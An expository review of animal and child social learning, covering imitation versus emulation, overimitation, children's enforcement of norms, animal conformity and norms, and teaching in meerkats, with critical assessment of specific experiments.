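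Apes can copy bodily movements under some conditions. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* cites experiments in which chimpanzees and an orangutan, after learning to "do as I do", copied new gestures, though less accurately than children would. It also describes a young chimpanzee that made the movements of nut cracking while watching an older one, although it had neither hammer nor nut and so no result to emulate. But *The direct perception hypothesis* describes captive chimpanzees that kept begging in their usual, unsuccessful way even though trained companions were getting food with a different gesture. Tennie and colleagues suggest that apes may lack the motivation to copy actions more than they lack the ability, which would fit both kinds of evidence.

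### Can apes learn what they cannot invent?

If apes seldom imitate, something else must keep their traditions going. Tennie, Call and Tomasello proposed in 2009 that each ape reinvents its group's techniques. They used the term "zone of latent solutions" for the range of behaviour that members of a species can invent individually. On this view, a young chimpanzee at a termite mound learns from others where to go and what to use, but works out for itself how to fish for termites. Apes supposedly cannot copy know-how that none of them could have invented. Social learning still affects how common a technique becomes in a group. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* emphasises this point when it applies the same argument to early human ancestors.

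Captive apes sometimes reinvent wild techniques. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees without a demonstrator began to scoop with sticks, as some wild chimpanzees do to gather algae from water. The paper also gives little weight to success in two-action tests, because pigeons, monkeys and even reptiles have passed them.

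But an animal that could invent a technique may still have learnt it from another. Most people could probably work out how to peel an orange, but nearly all of them saw someone do it first. A more decisive test would use a technique that animals don't invent on their own, even with time and motivation, but do acquire after watching a skilled demonstrator.

Koops and colleagues tried the first half of this test in the wild. For more than a year, they supplied nuts and stones to chimpanzees from a community that does not crack nuts. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits, and none cracked a nut. Critics replied that many of the chimpanzees may not have wanted nuts. The experiment also had no skilled demonstrator, so it could not show that the chimpanzees would have learnt from one.

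*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. The researchers gave each group a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer slide back. About 75 balls lay nearby. No chimpanzee succeeded in three months, and there was no sign of success in a further eight months, when the researchers did not monitor the boxes directly.

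The researchers then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learnt to use the box. All had been close by for at least nine successful operations before their own first success. But one female, Renate, observed 406 successes and never managed it herself.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues used network-based diffusion analysis to estimate the effect of watching. Their model was additive:

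learning rate after *n* observations = rate without any × (1 + *sn*)

The data were compatible with any value of *s* from 0.461 upwards. At that lower limit, a chimpanzee with ten observations would learn 5.6 times as fast as one with none. Observations also predicted how soon chimpanzees already handling the box would solve it, so the model's activity probably did more than attract them to the box.

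Besides introducing a trained chimpanzee in the second phase, the researchers fixed the box to the mesh of the indoor building and had a person supply the peanuts after each success. No group faced this setup without a trained chimpanzee to watch. Thieves had also taken most of the video recordings of the first phase, though the 71 that survived show chimpanzees trying hard to get at the food. These are reasons for some caution, but no chimpanzee succeeded in the three months of the first phase, so the results of the second are unlikely to owe much to chance.

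Even so, the chimpanzees may not have imitated. Both models used the same sequence, so learners had no alternative action to match. A chimpanzee could have noticed that balls go into drawers and worked out the movements by itself. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that the animals copied know-how, but acknowledge that other experiments must establish whether simpler kinds of social learning would have been enough.

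Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a small box with sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, which brought no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid. Three colonies without a trained bee had closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box. One pushed a blue tab fully aside but went no further. Even the bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the experimenters temporarily put sugar under it.

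Bridges and colleagues then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators. Five learnt to open the box within 13.3 hours together, although they never received a reward for the blue tab alone. All five had watched demonstrators squeeze between the tabs in one continuous movement, and they used the same technique, which looks like copying the action. None of the five bees that watched the other technique, two separate pushes, learnt to open the box, so nobody knows whether a learner would have matched it. The observers often walked close behind the demonstrators as the box was opened, which brought them to the blue tab at the right moment, so local enhancement might account for much of what they learnt.

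Whiten's *Diverse species readily acquire copies of novel actions from others* (2024) collects more than 20 experiments with mammals, birds, fish and insects in which animals learnt behaviours from others that none acquired alone. In many of them, the learners also matched whichever of two alternative actions the others used. In *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, Thornton and Mesoudi agree with Whiten that the claims behind the latent-solutions approach are no longer tenable.

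No such experiment can prove that animals would never invent a behaviour on their own. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* discusses a study in which five chimpanzees tested alone discovered only part of a tool-modifying technique, while some in a group without a trained model eventually discovered all of it. A defender of latent solutions can therefore always ask for more animals and more time. But the hypothesis is untestable if no amount of failure counts against it, and 66 chimpanzees over three months seems a reasonable standard. The evidence since 2024 makes it hard to maintain that animals can learn only what they would have invented anyway. It is much less clear that they learn by copying the form of actions, which is a separate question that the phrase "know-how copying" tends to obscure.

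Apes also fail to invent some techniques or learn them from others. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees did not learn to make and use sharp stone flakes after seeing various demonstrations. Four adults are too few to settle what the species can do.

### Crows that make tools

New Caledonian crows use twigs to fish for grubs, and in some regions they cut tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. The shapes of the leaf tools vary from place to place, which suggests a tradition. Kenward and colleagues (2006) raised four chicks by hand. Their human foster parent regularly showed two of them how to get food with a twig, while the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began to use twigs successfully at similar ages.

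The young crows began with fixed movements that resembled parts of the adult skill, which means much of that skill must be inherited. But the two birds that saw demonstrations did handle and insert twigs more often than the others, and they preferred objects that their foster parent had handled. Rutz and colleagues found that young Hawaiian crows, which are only distantly related, also develop tool use without training or adult example. Someone who had only watched wild crows with their tool-using parents might have concluded that the young learned the whole skill from them.

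The most elaborate leaf tools may be different. A crow makes them by cutting a leaf in up to four steps, so that the tool is sturdy at one end and pointed at the other. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* reports that captive adults that were already good with sticks did not make these stepped tools when given pandanus leaves. Holzhaider, Hunt and Gray found in *Social learning in New Caledonian crows* that wild juveniles watch their parents closely and take more than a year to reach adult skill with leaf tools. *Development of cognition in corvids* mentions the three researchers' suggestion that the birds may have a sensitive period early in life, in which they remember what they see their parents make. If so, the captive adults might have failed because they were given the leaves too late in life.

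A crow could reproduce its parents' tools without copying their movements, by remembering what a finished tool looks like and cutting until its own matches. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* tested this with crows that had learnt to choose pieces of card of a certain size for a reward. When they later tore card with no example in view, they produced pieces of about the rewarded size, and one crow trimmed pieces that were too long. Copying tools this way would be emulation, and it could preserve a local shape for generations. But the crows in the experiment copied size, and had been rewarded for choosing it. No one has shown that young wild crows learn a tool's stepped outline this way.

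### Matching a seen action to one's own body

An imitator's brain has to convert the sight of someone else's movement into the right commands to its own muscles. This difficulty, which an emulator avoids, is called the correspondence problem. To copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, for example, a baby has to move a tongue that it can feel but cannot see. Robots have the same problem, such as when a machine with a two-fingered gripper has to copy a human hand.

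In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants between 12 and 21 days old imitated facial gestures, such as opening the mouth and sticking out the tongue. They later reported the same in newborns. Infants this young have had little time to learn what their own faces look like. Meltzoff and Moore proposed that the brain represents seen and felt movements in a common form from birth, so an infant can compare the two directly.

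Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues hold that infants acquire the ability to copy movements by association. Whenever an infant sees a movement while making it, the link between seeing and making that movement becomes stronger. This happens when the infant watches its own hands, looks in a mirror or claps along with others. For facial movements, the most useful experience is being imitated. When a baby opens its mouth and its mother does the same in reply, the baby sees the gesture while feeling it.

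On this account, different experience should produce different links between seeing an action and doing it. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007 by training adults to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated the muscle of their little finger more than that of their index finger. This shows that experience can change the links in adults, but not that it built them in infancy. More direct evidence comes from infants. Essler and colleagues reported in 2023 that infants whose mothers imitated them more at 14 months imitated more themselves at 18 months. Mothers and infants may resemble each other for other reasons, so this correlation supports the account without proving it.

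The inborn account depends most on evidence from newborns, which has weakened. In a 2016 study, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues showed 106 infants 11 different displays, including two with objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Many earlier studies had used only two or three gestures. The infants were no more likely to stick out their tongues when they saw someone doing so than when they saw other displays. Susan Jones found that babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and when they hear music, so the gesture may just express interest.

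Meltzoff and colleagues criticised the procedure, reanalysed the same data and found imitation of tongue protrusion. A 2021 meta-analysis by Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 articles and found that newborns did appear to imitate, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. But the results varied widely depending on which research group did the study, and none of 13 differences in method explained the variation. Either some laboratories have a skill that nobody has identified, or flexible analysis has produced effects where there are none. Even Meltzoff's reanalysis found imitation of only one gesture, so newborn imitation is now weak evidence for a general inborn ability to imitate. The associative learning account has the advantage of predicting which experiences should matter, although researchers still know little about how much of each an ordinary infant gets.

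### Why children copy needless steps

The children who kept putting the rod into the top of Horner and Whiten's clear box were overimitating, which means copying steps that do nothing to achieve the visible goal. The chimpanzees with the opaque box also copied a needless step, but they could not see that it was needless.

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil named children's copying of needless steps "overimitation" in 2007 and tried to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to spot such steps. For example, an adult might tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy dinosaur, and the experimenter praised the child for saying that the feather was unnecessary. The same children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes with needless steps, and copied those steps even when they thought the experiment was over or the experimenter had told them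 directly to leave out anything silly. They copied far less when the needless action involved an object that wasn't physically connected to the one holding the prize.

Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object are part of how it works. This causal explanation fits the effect of physical connection well, and it accounts for why children copy when they are alone and have been told not to. A related proposal is that children copy everything first and drop the useless parts later, which is sensible because they are surrounded by objects whose workings they cannot see.

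Yet children of this age can often tell that a step is unnecessary. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator had said "Oops". Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) point out in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* that children may keep using a long method after seeing a short one if the adult who showed them the long method stays in the room. This is harder to reconcile with the causal explanation, because children who have just seen the prize come out without the extra steps can hardly believe that those steps are necessary.

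The effect of the adult's presence is the best evidence for an affiliative explanation, that children copy to be like the other person or to get on with them. This does not easily explain why some children copied when they were alone. It also implies that children should copy someone less if they dislike that person, which Schleihauf and Hoehl tested with 89 German children aged about five.

The children sat painting with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Then either the adult who had torn the picture or the one who had helped showed the children how to get a marble out of a transparent box. The demonstrator clapped, pushed a lever, tapped a rod against the palm and pressed a button, none of which did anything. Only inserting the rod, which had a magnet, brought out the marble. Left alone with the box, the children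 copied the needless steps as much from the adult who had torn the picture as from the one who had helped.

The other adult then showed the short method, and the children had another turn. Both groups took needless steps less often than before. Only the children who had seen the helper use the long method and the culprit use the short one still took them more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

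Schleihauf and Hoehl infer that children copy through two processes. At first they copy quickly and without much thought, especially actions on the box itself. Once they know of another solution, they consider whom they want to follow. This would explain why there is good evidence for both causal and affiliative explanations. But before the second demonstration, the children knew only one way to get a marble, so they had reason to use it if it worked, even if a disagreeable adult had shown it to them. The groups of around 30 children were also sized to detect fairly large effects, so the study may have missed a modest preference for the helper in the first phase.

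According to the normative explanation, children copy the extra steps because they see them as part of the proper way to do the task, like clinking glasses before drinking. The best evidence for this comes from Ben Kenward, who found that most of the three- and five-year-olds he tested protested when a puppet left out a needless step. They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal, so they cannot have been warning it that the method would fail. However, the protests don't establish why the children copied in the first place, since a child may copy automatically and only afterwards come to regard the action as correct. Children also generally copy actions on the container, such as pressing a useless button, more readily than actions away from it, such as clapping, and it isn't obvious why a norm should apply more to one than to the other.

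The three explanations are compatible, and a child may copy for different reasons on different occasions. The causal explanation seems strongest when a child first encounters an unfamiliar device, and the social ones seem strongest when the child already knows a quicker way.

### Differences between cultures and between experiments

In 2010, Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found that Bushman children in southern Africa copied needless steps about as much as children in Brisbane, Australia. This seemed to confirm that overimitation appears to a similar degree everywhere, as it should if it is a fixed part of human childhood.

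In a study published in 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found a different result in the Central African Republic. Among children who got the reward, 60 per cent of the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, emulated instead of imitating, compared with 15 per cent of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Aka adults overimitated more than Aka children, with only 11 per cent emulating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overimitation is strongest in the young. By contrast, Schleihauf and Hoehl report a third comparison in which children in Borroloola, a remote Australian town with a largely Aboriginal population, copied more faithfully than children in Brisbane.

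Cultures may differ in how much they expect children to follow adults, but children may also differ in how they understand the test. Schleihauf and Hoehl note that German children are used to being taught one-to-one by an adult. A child without this experience may be less likely to see a stranger with a puzzle box as someone to copy. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, object more generally that researchers have built their concepts and methods around Western samples and then treated the results as typical of humans.

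In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) extend such doubts to the whole field. Most experiments use a puzzle box with a prize inside, although many customs that children learn, such as preparing bread for the ancestors on the Day of the Dead, have no visible result. The demonstrator is usually an adult the child doesn't know, and papers rarely say how long the two played together beforehand. Studies with parents, teachers, puppets and robots as demonstrators have produced mixed results. Prizes may matter too, because a child who badly wants a sticker might copy everything to be safe.

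Scoring can also hide differences in how closely children copy. If an adult taps a box three times, a child who taps it once typically gets the same score as one who taps it three times, and the order of the steps often doesn't count. Some of what researchers score as overimitation may therefore be a loose reconstruction of the procedure. But the number and order of the movements can be essential in a prayer or a formal greeting.

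Experimenters also influence children through what they say. Many answer a child's question with a standard phrase such as "do it however you want", but few report what the children asked or how they themselves responded when a child tried to correct them. Marin and colleagues recommend recording all this and provide a checklist.

Their article contains no new experiment, so it doesn't show how much any of these details has altered the published rates. The criticism affects comparisons between cultures most, because a difference in familiarity with strangers, prizes or tests could be mistaken for a difference in the tendency to copy. It weakens the basic finding less, and Marin and colleagues themselves note considerable evidence that children continue to overimitate even after they have had a chance to explore the apparatus.

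## When a habit becomes a rule

A child who copies an adult by tapping a box before opening it may think that people usually open the box this way, or that they ought to. "How things are done" can mean either, or something in between. Suppose nearly everyone on a park path walks on the right.

Walkers may all keep to the right because the left side is muddy. Each would then stay on the right even if all the others crossed over, so this is only a habit that many people share.

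If both sides of a path are dry, people may keep right because the others do and they want to avoid collisions. This is a convention, and each walker would change sides if everybody else did. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines conventions as behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Its test is to imagine editing someone's memory. Suppose we replace some of a walker's memories of people keeping right with memories of people keeping left. If he becomes more likely to keep left as we replace more memories, he is following a convention.

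Finally, keeping right is a norm if walkers expect it of one another and disapprove of those who don't do it. A norm is easiest to recognise when, for example, a woman on a bench tells someone off for walking on the left side of an empty path, where he is in nobody's way. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by what people expect, as Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) explain in *Young children's protest*. A convention needs only an empirical expectation, the belief that others will keep right. A norm also needs a normative expectation, the belief that others expect you to keep right.

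People may start walking on one side of a path because the other side is muddy. After the mud dries, they may keep to that side to avoid collisions, and later they may begin to scold anyone who does not. Counting the walkers on each side would not show that the reason had changed. To tell the three reasons apart, an observer has to see what happens when someone walks on the other side.

### Children who correct a puppet

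Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, had young children watch such a breach. In a game called daxing, an adult made a bat from two pieces of wood and used it to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet named Max said he would dax, then tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult showed both actions as equally good and named no game, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

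The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, giving each child two tasks in each condition. When Max made a mistake, the three-year-olds objected in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", in a little under half of the tasks, but they rarely did so in the control condition. The two-year-olds responded differently in the two conditions only when the researchers also counted plain commands, such as "Take the stick!".

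The children in the control condition had not learnt a game, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which another 24 three-year-olds all did. Every child first built with some blocks and then learnt a game with them. One block served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max then announced either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built with the blocks. The children objected much more when he had said he was joining the game. Another 24 two-year-olds, who played simpler games without a die, also objected more in this case, but they gave commands rather than using normative language.

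In these experiments, the adult had named the games and explained how to play them. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left out the names and explanations. They showed 64 three-year-olds an adult using unfamiliar objects. For half the children, he handled them confidently, as if he knew what they were for. For the others, he looked puzzled and seemed to improvise. Max then did something different with the objects. The children objected in an average of 2.47 out of four tasks after the confident performance and 1.13 after the improvised one. It made no difference whether the adult had addressed the child by name and made eye contact or had sat at another table as a stranger.

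In a later paper, *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and colleagues report that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one action, even when nothing the adult said or did suggested one, and enforced it on others. They call children of this age "promiscuous normativists". But the children in the 2011 experiment may also have been unusually ready to correct Max. He had begun by making silly mistakes, such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and if a child didn't step in, the experimenter had asked the child to help him.

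### Protest or surprise

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes explains these protests similarly to how she explains imitation, by association. A child who has seen an adult do something expects to see it again, along with the approval or warm feeling that went with it. When the puppet does something else, the child is unpleasantly surprised and tries to restore what is familiar. The child uses words like "no" and "must" because it has learnt that they make others change what they are doing. On this account, the child need not have any idea of what the group approves of.

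The controls rule out the simplest form of this explanation. Max performed the same action in both conditions, so the children were not just objecting to an action they disliked. In the second experiment he was building with blocks, which they had just done themselves, so they were not objecting to something unfamiliar either. But the controls cannot exclude an expectation that depends on the situation. A child may have learnt that certain movements follow the word "dax" and be surprised when they don't.

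The children might also have objected because Max did something different from what they had just done. Those who saw the confident adult copied him more often, so they would have had more occasions to object for this reason. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared only tasks in which the child had copied the whole action. The children still objected more often after the confident performance, in 70 per cent of these tasks compared with 42 per cent. But in the 20 tasks in which children had not copied the adult at all, they protested only once. These children may not have been interested in the objects, or children may mainly defend what they have done themselves.

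Brandl and colleagues suggest three other reasons for the protests. The children may have felt that Max was disobeying the adult, or noticed that he said one thing and did another. They may also have thought he was unable to do the action and needed help. In an experiment with Turkish two- and three-year-olds, children used normative language just as much when the puppet's hands were tied.

To test this last possibility, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. When a figure said it would cross the road and then crossed at a red light, only five children commented, although nearly all knew the rule. When it said it would cross the road but walked across the yard instead, about two in five commented. Children do notice when words and actions don't match. But the figure that crossed at red was a toy in a story, and many children have seen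 adults cross at red. A story version of daxing prompted normative protest from 15 of 32 children, but that story also included a mismatch between words and actions.

A mismatch cannot explain all the results. In the 2011 experiment, Max said only "Now I have that", which did not commit him to any particular action. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) used location to indicate whether the game was being played. The same ordinary action was a mistake in one place and acceptable in another, and three-year-olds told the two apart.

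Brandl and colleagues review two further experiments in which children's protests are harder to explain as surprise. In one, three-year-olds enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group, but objected to moral wrongs by anyone. Heyes could reply that the children had weaker expectations of outsiders. In the other, children defended a player's right to play in the usual way when someone wrongly told the player to stop. The player had done nothing surprising, and the children were protesting against the order to stop.

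Researchers also disagree about whether the rules of a game are norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that they are not, because they define the game. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess but has not necessarily offended anyone. A stricter test would use an arbitrary action outside any game and check whether the child expects others to approve of those who conform. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* proposes a test of this kind for infants. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* points out that it is difficult to separate what a group does from what it approves of, because a group that does one thing while approving of another looks odd.

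The protests are good evidence that three-year-olds treat some actions as mistakes in one situation but not in another, and that they correct people who make those mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the children know the group expects everyone to comply. Bicchieri's definition of a norm includes that expectation, so children this age may have learnt the rule without yet understanding it as a norm.

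### Monkeys that change their food

Animal researchers often use "norm" for whatever most of a group does. In *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013) report that wild vervet monkeys gave up their own food preferences for "group norms" that were new to them. The researchers gave several groups maize dyed pink or blue, and made one colour taste bitter. Some groups learnt to eat pink and others blue. Months later, they offered both colours without the bitterness.

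By then the groups had infants that had never tasted either colour. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of the 27 infants at first ate only the colour their mother preferred. Males that moved between a pink-eating group and a blue-eating one had learnt to avoid the colour their new companions ate, yet all except one switched to it.

The infants may have just fed beside their mothers, which would be local enhancement. The males' switch is more surprising, but they need not have been following the majority. A newcomer might have taken the residents' choice as a sign that the food he remembered as bitter was good there, joined the crowd at one pile of maize, or copied one important animal. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* describes a later experiment in which researchers gave wild vervets peanuts in the shell. The monkeys mostly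 adopted the technique that worked best and those used by high-ranking animals. There was only weak evidence that they tended to copy whatever technique they saw most often.

A single animal, rather than a majority, may be enough to change another's preference. *Social modulation of decision-making* reports that rats that had learnt which of two foods tasted better lost much of their preference for it after 30 minutes with a rat that had eaten the other, and that the smell of that rat's breath was enough to cause the change.

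In the experiment with two pipes, some chimpanzees discovered the other group's technique but later went back to their own group's. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned* notes that this apparent conformity might just have been a return to what they had learnt first. This can't explain the behaviour of the male vervets, which gave up what they had learnt first. But *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* (2026) describes the evidence for conformity in animals as mixed. Sticklebacks conform, but guppies and captive chimpanzees that change groups don't.

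Even if the male vervets did follow the majority, that would not show that the group had the kind of norm illustrated by the woman on the bench, because nobody has shown that residents treated a male worse for eating the wrong colour.

### Do any animals have norms?

Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, think that some animals may well have norms, although they consider the evidence only suggestive so far. Their argument has three premises:

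1. A community has a norm if its members behave alike in some respect and social incentives keep them doing so.
2. Members of some animal communities behave alike in ways that are not simply responses to the same surroundings or needs.
3. Other members reward those who conform to some of these patterns, or make things worse for those who don't.

The premise about incentives defines a norm by what a community does rather than by what its members think. Andrews and colleagues defend this by pointing out that researchers disagree about what goes on in people's minds when they follow norms, so there is no agreed human standard to measure other animals against. Their definition includes rewards as well as punishments, because being welcomed can keep people following a norm as effectively as being scolded.

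The obvious objection is that this definition is too broad. When Mormon crickets march in a swarm, those behind eat any that stop, so every cricket keeps marching. Andrews and colleagues accept that this counts as a norm and say the breadth is deliberate, because researchers can narrow the definition once they know what they have found. That is a reasonable way to begin research. But if the crickets' marching is a norm, having norms is weak evidence that an animal has a sense of what one ought to do.

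There is strong evidence that animals in the same group behave alike, but much weaker evidence that others in the group help maintain that behaviour. Female vervets groom males that take part in fights with other groups and attack males that don't. Among cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, males chase away females that eat the larger fish's mucus instead, though the male presumably loses a meal too when the larger fish leaves. Of two chimpanzees that joined a new community, the one that adopted the local females' arbitrary custom of walking with crossed arms was better integrated than the one that didn't. Conforming may have helped her fit in, but with only two animals to compare, she may instead have been the friendlier one and picked up the habit because she spent more time with the others.

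Many theorists would reject this definition. Some hold that a norm requires punishment by third parties, meaning individuals the breach did not harm. In the laboratory, chimpanzees did not collapse a food tray to stop a thief from eating food it had stolen from another chimpanzee. Andrews and colleagues reply that researchers also disagree about how often people punish as third parties outside experiments that use money.

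Michael Tomasello thinks norms depend on a shared commitment, a sense of what "we" are doing together and owe one another. *Young children enforce social norms* likewise attributes children's protests to their growing identification with their cultural group. The philosopher John Searle, who has a related view of institutions, mentions Imo, a Japanese macaque who began washing sand off potatoes and whose habit became a tradition in her troop. Washing removes sand whether or not anyone agrees that it should, but a piece of paper is money only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle thinks only humans create statuses that depend on collective acceptance.

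Any definition strict enough to exclude animals may also exclude young children. Bicchieri's definition requires people to have beliefs about what others believe, an ability that most developmental psychologists think appears at about four and a half. By her standard, the three-year-olds who corrected Max had no norms. Tomasello's view avoids this difficulty, because a three-year-old may have a sense of playing together without being able to reason about beliefs. But then the case against animal norms depends on whether apes lack that sense. Some researchers see a shared goal in the group hunts of chimpanzees at Taï, while Tomasello thinks each hunter pursues its own.

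Heyes takes a middle position. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, describe three elements in her account: compliance, enforcement, and commentary (talking about what is appropriate). In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes says compliance and enforcement together are enough for an implicit norm, and only explicit norms need language. Enforcers don't have to intend to make newcomers conform.

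Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also base their definition on sanctions but add further conditions. In their theory, people act by predicting what a person like themselves would do in the situation, much as a language model predicts the next words of a text. A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval, and it also influences people who only see or hear of it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, even though the remark doesn't punish the prime minister. They call behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it and that convention holds widely among people who are mostly strangers. A family's way of celebrating birthdays is therefore a convention but not a norm.

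This definition excludes the crickets, since they don't learn from precedent which neighbours to eat. It would probably also exclude any group of monkeys small enough for all its members to know one another. That seems too strict, because small human communities have norms too. The theory is mainly about adults who already know their culture, and restricting it to strangers suits that purpose better than it suits comparing species.

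If researchers found that vervets in a group that eats blue food refused to groom males that ate pink, Andrews and colleagues would have the social incentive they are looking for. Heyes would recognise an implicit norm if these refusals were why newcomers switched to blue. Tomasello would still want evidence of a shared commitment, and Leibo and colleagues would ask whether the monkeys had learnt from one another whom to refuse.

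## Teaching by animals and people

A young chimpanzee at a termite mound usually learns from its mother while she gets her own food. Whiten and Rutz point out that most research on social learning concerns individuals like her, who go about their normal business. A teacher, by contrast, does something extra that helps the learner. Researchers disagree about whether the teacher must also intend to help.

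In 1992, Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed that an animal teaches if it meets three criteria:

1. It changes its behaviour only when a naive observer is present.
2. The change costs it something, or at least brings it no immediate benefit.
3. As a result, the observer acquires knowledge or a skill sooner or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learnt.

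Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, contrast these criteria, which don't mention what the teacher thinks, with two definitions that do. Kruger and Tomasello count behavior as teaching only if one animal intends another to learn something. For Strauss and Ziv, a teacher acts to increase the knowledge of someone who lacks it or has a false belief, so the teacher needs some idea of what the pupil believes.

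The definitions give different answers even in ordinary cases. A lecturer whose audience learns nothing has taught if intent is what matters, but fails Caro and Hauser's third criterion. A piano tutor who is paid at the end of each lesson may fail the second. An ant that leads another ant to food can meet all three, though few people would say it has any idea what the other ant believes. A chimpanzee mother who fishes for termites exactly as she would alone isn't teaching under either kind of definition, however much her infant learns.

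Another problem with Caro and Hauser's criteria is that parents may meet them just by feeding their young. The parents change their behaviour at some disadvantage to themselves, and the young may acquire a taste for the food, but the parents would feed them even if they learnt nothing. In *Lessons from animal teaching*, Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) therefore ask in such cases for evidence that natural selection has modified the behaviour to promote learning. They accept that the criteria will miss some real teaching, such as teaching that also benefits the teacher immediately, because Caro and Hauser designed them to avoid false reports of teaching.

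Nobody can observe an animal's intentions directly, so defining teaching by intent tends to limit it to humans before other species have been studied. Caro and Hauser's definition is more useful for comparing species, as long as researchers don't assume that an animal that meets it has a humanlike mind.

### Meerkats and scorpions

Meerkats live in groups in the dry regions of southern Africa, and adults other than the parents help feed the pups. Much of their prey is hard to handle, including scorpions, which can sting. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe studied 13 groups in South Africa's Kuruman River Reserve, according to the newspaper Mail & Guardian, and published their results in 2006.

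An adult meerkat normally eats its prey as soon as it catches it. When the group has young pups, the adult often kills or disables the prey first, for example by removing a scorpion's sting, and carries it to a begging pup. The journalist Susan Milius reports that Thornton and McAuliffe recorded more than 2,000 such feedings. The youngest pups received 65 per cent of their prey alive and the oldest almost 90 per cent. The proportions of dead, disabled and intact prey change with age, though people often describe the three kinds as successive stages.

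The second criterion is that the teacher must lose something by teaching. An adult that gives a pup live prey stays to watch, and according to the University of Cambridge, it nudges the prey towards a reluctant pup or retrieves prey that wanders off. Sohn's *Feeding School for Meerkats* reports that adults retrieved escaped prey only about a quarter of the time, so they presumably lost many meals. They didn't give live prey only to older pups that could kill it, so they probably weren't doing it to avoid killing the prey themselves. The loss seems modest, however, since Thornton found no effect on the helpers' weight.

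To test whether pups benefit, Thornton and McAuliffe gave some of them live, stingless scorpions for three days and others an equivalent amount of hard-boiled egg. All the pups that had practiced on scorpions then subdued a new live one, while two-thirds of the egg-fed pups let theirs escape. The egg-fed pups may have failed partly because scorpions were unfamiliar to them. But Hoppitt and colleagues report that pups given live scorpions also did better than siblings given dead ones, even though those siblings knew the smell and taste of scorpions and lacked only the practice.

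In this experiment, people gave the pups the scorpions. The results show that practice with disabled prey helps, and pups depend on adults for that practice because they very rarely find mobile prey themselves. The experiment does not show whether the gradual increase in difficulty matters, because no group of pups got the same prey in a different order.

Thornton and McAuliffe also tested how adults choose what to bring. When they played recordings of older pups' begging calls to groups with young pups, the adults brought more live prey, although the pups were too young to handle it. When they played young pups' calls to groups with older pups, the adults brought more dead prey.

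The adults could be following a simple rule of leaving prey alive more often when the begging sounds older. The rule normally works because a pup's voice and skill both change with age. Schools do something similar when they place children in classes by date of birth without testing what each child knows. An adult that kept track of what the pups could do should have ignored the misleading recordings. Adults do respond to a pup's behaviour, and may disable prey further if the pup struggles with it, but they can see a struggle without knowing what the pup knows.

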